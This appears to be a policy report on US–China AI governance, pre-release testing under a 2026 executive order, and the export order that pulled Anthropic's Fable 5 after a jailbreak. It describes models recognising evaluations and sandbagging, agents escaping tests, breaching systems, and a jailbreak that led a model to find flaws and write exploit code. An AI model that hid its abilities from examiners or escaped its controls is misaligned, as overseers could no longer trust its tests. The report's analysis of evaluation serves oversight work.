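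If an American company's agents escaped from a test and shut down a hospital in Shanghai, Chinese officials who had received no warning might mistake the accident for an attack. A message within hours could prevent retaliation, if China believed it. VOA reports that Australia has already accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health portal, so an accident that crosses a border is realistic.

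The channel would not limit what either country builds, but it could indirectly help a later agreement. Shared reports of accidents could make both governments more afraid of racing, and in the Leuven model that fear stops the follower from sprinting. However, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries currently allow.

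### Whether the language of a race helps

Treating AI as a strategic asset has probably helped the prospects for agreement by bringing AI to a summit between two presidents. But the same view makes agreement harder when each side believes that the first to build superintelligence will dominate the other. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that this belief, common among American policymakers and think tanks, has helped lock the two countries into their contest.

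Anthropic itself contributes to this by arguing, in an essay on AI leadership in 2028, that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei likewise wants China to join a slowdown while the United States restricts China's access to chips and stops it from copying American models.

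These aims may be compatible. Fewer chips would give China less to gain from cheating, and a larger lead would let the United States wait longer for inspectors' results. However, China has little reason to sign a deal that keeps it behind. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China would refuse any deal that left it permanently behind. Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade limits to get a mutual agreement. Such a threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it could also confirm China's suspicion that pacing is a way to hold it back.

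Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, objects to the language more than the controls. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, he says Amodei can't expect China to negotiate after calling it a "grave danger". He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more opposed to cooperating with it, but admits the study didn't cover political leaders. He would rather start from what both countries stand to lose.

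Beijing may be moving towards tighter control of China's AI models. A column in Business Standard cites reports that China's commerce ministry called in large technology companies to discuss whether and how to restrict exports of their best models. Officials reportedly also want to limit who can invest in AI start-ups. Chinese legal scholars have worked on ideas for a law that could keep frontier systems inside the country or withhold them from the public.

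China has gained influence abroad by offering cheap models, and the column takes Beijing's willingness to give up some of that influence as a sign that it is truly worried about security rather than protecting its industry. This inference is reasonable, but the evidence is thin. Governments have often used security as an excuse for trade restrictions, and Beijing might simply want to keep valuable technology from American competitors.

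Chinese export limits on AI models would both help and hinder an agreement. A government that approves each release has to know what its companies have built, which would help it report incidents and enforce any agreed limit. But foreign researchers can now download and test many Chinese models. If China stopped publishing its best models, the United States would know less about them and might assume the worst.

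### The middle powers' case against choosing a side

Countries other than the United States and China would be affected by this race but have little control over its pace. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from the Bennett School at the University of Cambridge, argues that the arms-race metaphor harms these countries by making their national interest look like a choice between two camps, when AI is also a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that can benefit many countries at once.

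Choosing a side also wouldn't make a country self-sufficient. Components make up about two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods, and even a national AI system needs chips, energy equipment and networks from several countries. The Bennett School therefore advises governments to find out exactly where they depend on a single supplier. They can then support open-source models, use public purchasing to help domestic firms, and enforce competition law. Vietnam, for example, combines a leading domestic company, research on local language models and foreign partners. Britain's approach is weaker because it has chosen to promote its AI industry while signalling that it will do less to enforce competition rules against the dominant technology companies.

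Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a study for the London institute Chatham House, divides the AI race into three: building the most advanced models, spreading AI through the economy, and finding new uses for it. Smaller countries have a better chance in the last two, especially if investors lose patience with the cost of frontier models. Bego calls her conclusions speculative and leaves out the possibility of artificial general intelligence. That omission could matter a great deal if the fourth camp is right about how fast AI is improving, because the race to build the most advanced models would then be much more important than the other two.

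The case against choosing a side is convincing on trade and industry. But neutrality offers less protection against accidents, because a neutral country can still be harmed by either side's models, as the breach in Australia shows. Bego also expects governments' pursuit of independence to produce rival blocs and incompatible systems.

A slowdown would be harder to agree on if there were more frontier developers. If each party had a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, independently of the others, there would be an 81% chance that two parties both kept it, but only a 53% chance that six all did. Middle powers that concentrate on using AI would not add to this problem. They would also have a strong interest in any agreement between Washington and Beijing, which might both admit inspectors from a neutral country more readily than each other's.

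## Can tests before release show which models are too dangerous?

A state that wants to control, license or slow down dangerous models has to know which models those are. The first camp can leave much of this to customers and courts, but the other three need a test that works before a model reaches many people. The Trump administration made its first direct attempt to create such a test in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. The order sorts models only by hacking ability, so skill at designing a biological weapon would not bring a model under it.

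### What section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 gave officials from the Treasury, the Defense Department, Homeland Security and other agencies 60 days to design a test and a procedure around it. Under the text in the Federal Register, the procedure has these steps:

1. Officials build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose the level at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. They share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".
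2. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model still under development is covered.
3. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency.
4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
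5. The developer and the government together choose the partners that will get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

In the fourth step, the 30 days come before a model's release to selected organisations, but many accounts misreport this. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) puts them before public release, and *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) mentions only "release". The difference can be months. Suppose a company plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone on 1 December. Under the order, the government could start work on 1 September. If the period ran before public release, it would start on 1 November, a month after the banks received the model. The order sets no waiting period before public release, and 30 days is a maximum,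 so a company could offer the government a week.

The order also sets no test score at which a company must hold a model back, and no official has to approve anything when the 30 days end. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section should be read "to authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

Giving the decision to the NSA has drawbacks for developers. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a company may not know beforehand whether its model is over a classified threshold, and that the public can't comment on the criteria as it usually can when federal agencies set standards. Foreign developers may also hesitate to hand a model to an American intelligence agency. But the NSA probably knows more about real attacks than any civilian regulator.

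### What is known of the August framework

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the voluntary framework the order called for "was complete by the deadline" of 1 August. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had sent in edits to a draft in late July, according to Fortune (2026). On 4 August, White House staff went through the text with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft.

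Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on that meeting, who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By their account, the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employees' access. Officials from several offices would take part. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Testing a nearly finished model gives a more accurate result than testing an early one, but leaves the company less time to fix any problems it finds.

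The framework leaves out open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. A review could do much more before release than after, because nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. Mahmood says open models trail the frontier by about three months. If so, an ability that the NSA finds in a closed model could appear in an unreviewed open model within months.

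According to The Next Web, the government has classified the benchmark and the thresholds but not the framework itself. It still hasn't made the framework public. Five Democratic senators asked for details on 3 August, and in September more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the government to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the secrecy helps the largest developers, because officials mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview. The secrecy may also weaken the review. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that firms won't volunteer for a review if they haven't seen its rules.

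The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four federal offices on 1 September for the framework's text, its list of participants and the legal authority behind it, according to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Two weeks later the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The administration then declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still unpublished as of early November 2026.

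### Whether the review works as a licence

In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare on 13 October, Conner (2026) describes the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. He had made the full argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, the left-leaning think tank where he works. He accepts that no single step amounts to a licence, but he argues that the administration now sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it early and, in at least one case, has decided when the public could have it.

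OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June 2026, but instead gave the model to a small group of partners. It said it did so at the government's request, which Sam Altman called "bad news". On 8 July the press reported that the administration had approved the launch, and OpenAI released the model publicly the next day. Conner thinks OpenAI had little choice, because two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Mondaq's *License To Model* makes the same connection and describes the framework as "backed by the threat of immediate imposition of export controls".

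Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the preview. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that federal officials vetted the participating organisations, whereas OpenAI says only that it had told the government about their participation. The episode is good evidence that the administration can delay a launch by asking, but it doesn't show how reviews under the framework work, because officials finished the framework more than a month later.

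The administration's answer rests largely on the word "voluntary" and on section 3(c). King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) reports that the White House also said in a social media post that it was not conducting AI model oversight, but that was before the action against Anthropic and the GPT-5.6 preview. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes an anonymous senior official who later defended the export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". This defence partly supports Conner, because a company's cooperation isn't entirely voluntary if it can lose its customers by refusing.

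Both sides can be right about the law. Section 3(c) only prevents officials from treating section 3 as a source of licensing power. Section 5 preserves every power that other laws give agencies, including export controls. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, notes that a mandatory permit scheme would need authority from Congress that the order doesn't invoke, and sees an attempt to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability. OpenAI would have broken no licensing law by launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but it would have risked a response from the Commerce Department.

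If a developer declined a review, released a covered model and faced no penalty, that would settle much of this dispute. Until that happens, Conner's description seems mostly right about the largest companies. An informal licence is also worse for a developer than a formal one in some ways, because it has no deadline, written reasons or appeal. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure and court review.

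He also worries about abuse, and imagines an administration that secretly makes one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and refuses the other. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but an outsider could rule it out only by seeing the list of partners and the reasons for choosing them.

### What ten runs of a simulated attack can show

Voluntary or not, the review can only be as good as its tests, and the American government publishes little about those. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* found that the Commerce Department's testing centre had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader, and had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI supplies some of the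 best public evidence on models' hacking ability.

AISI built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack from start to finish. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general sale, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. Ten runs of each version are too few to show that the model's ability doubled.

A 95% interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. When a model finishes 3 of 10 runs, the lower end is the success rate at which it would finish three or more only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would finish three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Statisticians call this interval exact because it uses the probability of each count instead of an approximation that fails for small samples. The last two rows of the table are hypothetical.

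| Runs finished | Success rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10, Claude Mythos Preview | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10, later version | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21% to 40% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 70% |

The first two intervals overlap from 26% to 65%. Two models can differ in ability even when their intervals overlap, so it helps to compare them directly. If both versions had the same ability and finished about half their runs on average, chance would still produce a gap of three or more runs, in either direction, about 26% of the time. AISI would need about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if their true success rates were 30% and 60%. The later version may well be better, but there are too few runs to show it.

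If officials set the threshold at finishing half of all runs, neither result would show whether the model met it. A threshold based on whether a model can complete the attack at all would be much easier to apply. No model gets through 32 steps of an intrusion by luck, so even one complete run is strong evidence of the ability. A test like this is therefore much better at showing that a dangerous skill exists than at measuring it or ruling it out.

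Attacks that take many steps create another difficulty. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, a model has the same chance of getting each one right, and one mistake ends the run. At 90% per step, the model would finish about 3% of runs, so ten runs would usually include no successes. At 96.3% it would finish 30%, and at 98.4% about 60%. Real models can often go back and correct a mistake, so this example exaggerates the effect. But a modest gain in reliability, perhaps from better tools rather than a better model, could still turn an apparent failure into a frequent success. Measuring how many steps each run completes would give earlier warning than counting only complete attacks.

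AISI's network also had no defenders trying to detect and stop the intruder. The result is good evidence of what Mythos could do to a poorly watched network, such as a small hospital's, but weaker evidence of what it could do to a large bank's.

### The biology trial and the models that came after it

Hacking is the easiest dangerous skill to test, because the whole attack can take place on computers. In biology, a model may give excellent answers and still not help a beginner who can't keep cells alive. The bills to license models or verifiers also cover biological weapons, so they need evidence about what people actually do in a laboratory.

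In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly divided 153 novices into one group with AI models and another with only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

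A randomised trial is better evidence than a written test because it measures what people can do with a model's help. This trial gives no sign that the models of the time turned many beginners into capable virologists, but with so few successes it can't rule out a fairly large effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 7 in favour of the AI group, so AI could have doubled the rate without the trial detecting it. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, though the differences could be due to chance.

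The trial's participants used models from mid-2025, so its results don't show what later models can do. Developers had released newer models by the time the results appeared, and Mythos followed two months later. Neither the commercial camp nor those who want licences can therefore cite the trial as evidence of whether a model from late 2026 is safe or dangerous. The laboratory work also took most of a summer, so examiners couldn't fit a similar trial into a 30-day review. They would have to rely on quicker tests and assume that these predict laboratory results, which the trial gave reason to doubt.

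### False alarms and missed abilities

A false alarm is a harmless model that a test flags as dangerous. Suppose officials examine 20 models, two of which are dangerous, using a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. On average, it will flag 1.8 dangerous models and 1.8 harmless ones, so half the alarms will be false even though the test looks accurate. Each false alarm can delay a product that hospitals and small businesses would have used to defend themselves.

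A test can also measure an ability correctly and still mislead about danger if attackers can already get the same ability elsewhere. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic said this was true of the skill that led to the June export order, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed. If they were right, withdrawing the model protected very little. Examiners should therefore compare each new model with what is already available, including open-weight models. However, many small increases in risk could each pass this comparison and add up to a large one.

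Missed abilities are probably the more serious problem for a government worried about catastrophe. If a model would succeed in one attack out of ten, a test of ten runs has a 35% chance of recording no successes. A criminal who can run the model a hundred times is almost certain to succeed at least once. Testers can also fail to bring out a model's full abilities, because some later users will put more time and computing into a single task than testers could.

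What examiners can learn depends on the kind of access they have. A model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out, so examiners need a version with its safeguards off to measure ability and the public version to measure the safeguards. With access to the weights, they could also study what happens inside the model or train it briefly on the task to see whether a hidden skill appears. The order promises the government "access" without specifying which kind. Deeper access would also make the government a more valuable target for spies, and the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems may attract attackers. It adds that the review could leave gaps if a major developer declined to take part or the criteria were too narrow.

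### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that its engineers had deliberately written to recognise an official emissions test and reduce pollution until the test was over. An AI model could learn to recognise tests and behave better during them without anyone intending it, because training rewards behaviour that scores well and tests often look different from real work. For example, a test may include a company with an invented name, an unrealistically simple computer network, or a neat goal that no customer would set.

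In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. The best models told the two apart much better than chance, though not as well as people did. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily cheat on it, and the models studied are now old. But evaluators can no longer trust test results on the grounds that models cannot tell when they are being tested.

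Such a model could mislead examiners by behaving better during the test than it does with customers, or by deliberately doing worse at a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging is the greater threat to the NSA's benchmark because the benchmark measures ability. One complete attack would still prove that the model has the skill, but a failure could mean that the model lacks the skill, that the examiners used the model badly, or that the model held back.

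Examiners can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. But a test realistic enough to fool a capable model must be very well isolated from real systems, as the break-ins by Anthropic's models showed.

### Results that would settle the question

Tests have already shown that some models have dangerous skills. It is still unclear whether tests can reliably show that other models lack such skills, but the evidence that would settle this is fairly easy to describe.

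- **Repeated runs.** Two teams that don't share results would test the same models, with at least 40 runs each on several networks, some of them defended. If the teams put the same models above the threshold, the test measures something about the models. If they disagree often, it mostly measures the testers.
- **A larger biology trial with current models.** To have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A clear increase would show that a model adds to the danger. A precise result close to zero would be good evidence that it doesn't yet, at least for beginners.
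- **Hidden abilities planted on purpose.** One team would train some models to conceal a harmless skill and mix them with ordinary ones, and examiners who didn't know which were which would try to find it. If they missed a third of the altered models, nobody should treat a failed hacking test as proof of safety.
- **A record of predictions.** Before each release, examiners would write down what they think the model can do. A year later, they would compare this with what users and attackers achieved. Many abilities that appeared only after release would count against relying on tests, and many flagged models that added nothing to what attackers already had would mean the threshold was too low.

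The last of these would take the longest, but a government would learn the most about its own test from it. The NSA could keep the tasks secret and still publish, after a delay, how many models it had flagged and how many of its predictions had proved wrong. The order as written doesn't require it to publish either number.

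## Do limits on access keep capabilities from rivals?

After a test shows that a model is dangerous, a government still has to keep the model's abilities from rival states and criminals. It can withhold the chips used to train and run models, the weights of a finished model, and the use of a model over the internet.

| | Chips | Weights | Use over the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a control works | Sellers need a licence to supply certain buyers | The developer guards the file, and the law may require a licence to send it abroad | The developer checks its customers and refuses some |
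| Who can evade it | Buyers with a front company or a foreign subsidiary; people who rent chips in another country | Spies, hackers and disloyal staff | Anyone with a false identity or a willing reseller |
| How evasion would show | Chips missing at an inspection; a foreign model that needed more computing than its maker could lawfully own | Unusual outgoing data, or perhaps nothing, because the original stays in place | Many linked accounts asking similar questions; a rival model that answers like the original |
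| What the evader gains | The means to train and run models | The whole model, permanently | Answers until the account closes |

A developer can improve its own model by sending a strong model a huge number of questions and training on the replies, a method called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to improve its Kimi K3 model.

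The article also suggests why Kimi K3 does well on general tests but much worse on hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would learn little about advanced hacking. Moonshot may instead have put less work into hacking. But if the filters do explain the gap, they can keep one dangerous skill from a rival that copies many of the model's other skills.

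### Chip controls on China

American companies need a licence to sell high-end AI chips to Chinese buyers. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department stated in guidance that this requirement covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, takes the guidance as a sign that American companies may have sold such chips to Chinese companies for over a year.

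The guidance lets firms keep using chips they already have. If a Chinese developer had bought 10,000 chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, it would now need a licence for more but could keep training models on the first 10,000. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which fall under the controls.

Enforcement looks weak. As of July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025. S&P Global (2026) reports that this was the longest gap since 2008, and that BIS was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

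Even well-enforced chip controls work slowly. They limit the models a rival can train in the coming years, but they don't stop it from using a model that an American company has just put on the internet.

### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government tried to control the use of a model directly. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was limited to a few Project Glasswing partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

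Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury secretary about the jailbreak.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, a notice from the Commerce Department telling a named company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to any destination worldwide or to any "'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire,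 Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and faced criminal and civil penalties if it didn't.

The order affected Americans because of the US rule on deemed exports, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Suppose a hospital in Chicago employs a Canadian programmer on a work visa. If she asked Fable 5 to check some code, the order would treat its answer as an export to Canada. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have stopped her request, because it came from Chicago.

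Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company's internal tools and automated agents can pass a foreign employee's request to a controlled model, even if the employee never opens Claude. To shut off access more narrowly, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of the person behind each request. It had no reliable way to check this in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Mondaq reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship data. This could make a narrower shut-off possible next time.

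Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, makes such assessments. According to S&P Global, Kessler also said that an is-informed letter doesn't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

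Anthropic replied on the first evening that the jailbreak essentially amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic later tested other models and found that even its small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit demonstration. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could also write it and find the same flaws.

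The company ran these tests itself and had a great deal to lose. But if the Kimi result is right, withholding Fable 5 did not deny China any of the abilities described in the Amazon report. The government's better argument is that a broader jailbreak of Fable 5 could have given the public Mythos 5's ability to find and exploit flaws. The two are the same model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, and Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 is more effective at this than any other model. Anthropic answers that nobody had found such a jailbreak, and that CAISI's researchers agreed both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

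The government eased the order in two steps. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that a second letter, on 26 June, exempted named partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter didn't mention Fable 5. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first for a few organisations, while the public still had access to neither model.

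On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. The company promised to look for security risks, work with officials on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

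### Whether access is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the government place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power. The second, under an existing regulation, lets BIS require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Mayer Brown finds some factual support for that risk in the models' reported hacking ability, but it finds no precedent for using the regulation against every foreigner in the world.

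A harder legal question is whether someone who uses a model receives any technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and that a Fable user sees only answers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think BIS doesn't already have it.

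The government could answer that distillation turns access into a transfer of the model's abilities. The essay compares this with ordinary programs, which companies distribute in a form that computers can run but people can hardly read. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code, yet the regulations don't count giving a foreigner the program in that form as a deemed export. The comparison is fairly convincing about the present rules but less so about what the rules should be, because distillation may be much easier than rebuilding source code by hand.

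The legal case is much stronger for weights, because handing them over gives the recipient the working model. But no entry on the export-control list covers them. The Biden administration wrote one as part of a wider rule in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

A court might have settled whether access is an export. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that no statute gave the Commerce Department that power. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The legal question is therefore still open, and the government can use the same method again.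 Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the review procedure in the June executive order.

### Rasser's steps between inaction and shutdown

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government had no suitable remedy for a flaw of uncertain seriousness. Martijn Rasser works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy organisation. He would match the remedy to the finding:

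| Finding | Remedy | Who would probably lose access |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A repair and monitoring | Nobody |
| A moderate increase in what misusers can do | Conditions on release, narrower access, more detailed logs | Some users |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access, required repairs | Most users |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review | Possibly everyone |

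Congress would create an independent agency, with CAISI as its technical core, to decide which row applies. The agency would normally review a model for 30 days before release. If someone reported an acute threat later, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency gave a written decision within 30 days. The government would carry the burden of proof, and courts could review the result.

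Under this plan, officials who received Amazon's report on 12 June would have had until 15 June to try the jailbreak on Fable 5 and on older models. If they had confirmed Anthropic's account, Fable 5 would have stayed available while the company trained its new filter. The full written decision could have come as late as mid-July, after the actual dispute had ended. The plan would mainly have provided a milder remedy in the meantime and a reason that others could examine.

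The scheme depends on how good the testing is in those first 72 hours. Rasser says the agency would only need to test a specific claim against results it already had, and notes that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations. But CAISI has roughly 30 staff, and a mistake in either direction could do harm. For example, testers who reproduced only the minor flaws might miss a broader jailbreak that used the same trick.

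They would also need a common measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting one with four criteria: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much work an attacker must do, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the June jailbreak would score low on the first. An agency could adopt the criteria, but it should do the scoring itself, because otherwise the companies would be judging their own products.

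The Center for Data Innovation proposes a simpler remedy, based on how researchers already report software flaws. The government would tell the company about a jailbreak in confidence and set a deadline for fixing it. This needs no new agency and would have suited the June case well. It would work less well when a company denies there is anything to fix.

All of these remedies assume that the developer still runs the model, so they would not work on an open-weight model after release.

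### How much time a lead gives defenders

If other developers eventually reach the same ability, limits on access can only delay its spread. The important number is how long it takes an open-weight model to match a closed one, because attackers can then use the ability without anyone's permission.

Estimates of the lag range from about four to seven months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January. This refers to general ability. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, compared two Chinese models with earlier closed ones:

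- **Short tasks.** On 70 tasks that each test a single skill, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.
- **Long attacks.** On a simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks.

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models seem to have caught up somewhat. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again. *How far behind are open models?* argues that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks suggest, which would make Epoch's four-month gap nearly eight months.

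Each of these figures describes abilities that open models have already matched. A government can't use them to predict how long the newest closed models will keep their lead, and AISI gives this warning about the large jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview in April. A joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 had mixed results. Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten runs, only months after Mythos Preview had done so in three of ten. On a separate test with 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's software, the leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The lead may be short for attacks on poorly defended networks and much longer for the hardest exploits.

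A government can compare the lead with the time defenders need. If they get a new model after some delay, use it to find flaws, and then repair them, their safety margin is

margin = lead − delay − patching time

Suppose patching takes three months, from finding the flaws to installing the repairs. With a four-month lead and no delay in receiving the model, defenders finish one month before an open model catches up. If they receive the model two months late, they finish one month after the open model catches up. The table assumes three months for patching throughout and varies the lead and the delay.

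| Lead | No delay | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month to spare | Nothing to spare | 1 month too late |
| 6 months | 3 months to spare | 2 months to spare | 1 month to spare |
| 7 months | 4 months to spare | 3 months to spare | 2 months to spare |

The June order kept Mythos 5 from Project Glasswing's partners for at least 14 days. With a four-month lead, the delay would have used up about half of the one-month margin, although the partners could still work with other models.

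Patching time also varies widely. A large bank may install a patch within days, while a small hospital may have to wait for a supplier to update its equipment. If the hospital takes six months, even a four-month lead with no delay leaves it exposed for two months. Faster patching would help it more than further restrictions on access.

Repairs also create a risk because some software makers publish corrected code before the update reaches users, and an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published but unshipped Firefox repairs into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so withholding a stronger model does not protect users during this gap. Software makers could protect them by shipping each repair when they publish its code.

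American developers have more money and computing power, so they would probably be ahead for a time even without access controls, and the controls should not be credited with the whole lead. If the lead would have been three months without controls and is four with them, the controls have added one month. Nobody has measured the actual difference. If true, Kratsios's two allegations against Moonshot would both imply that the controls have gaps and that better enforcement could add more time than the controls do now.

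### Stolen weights

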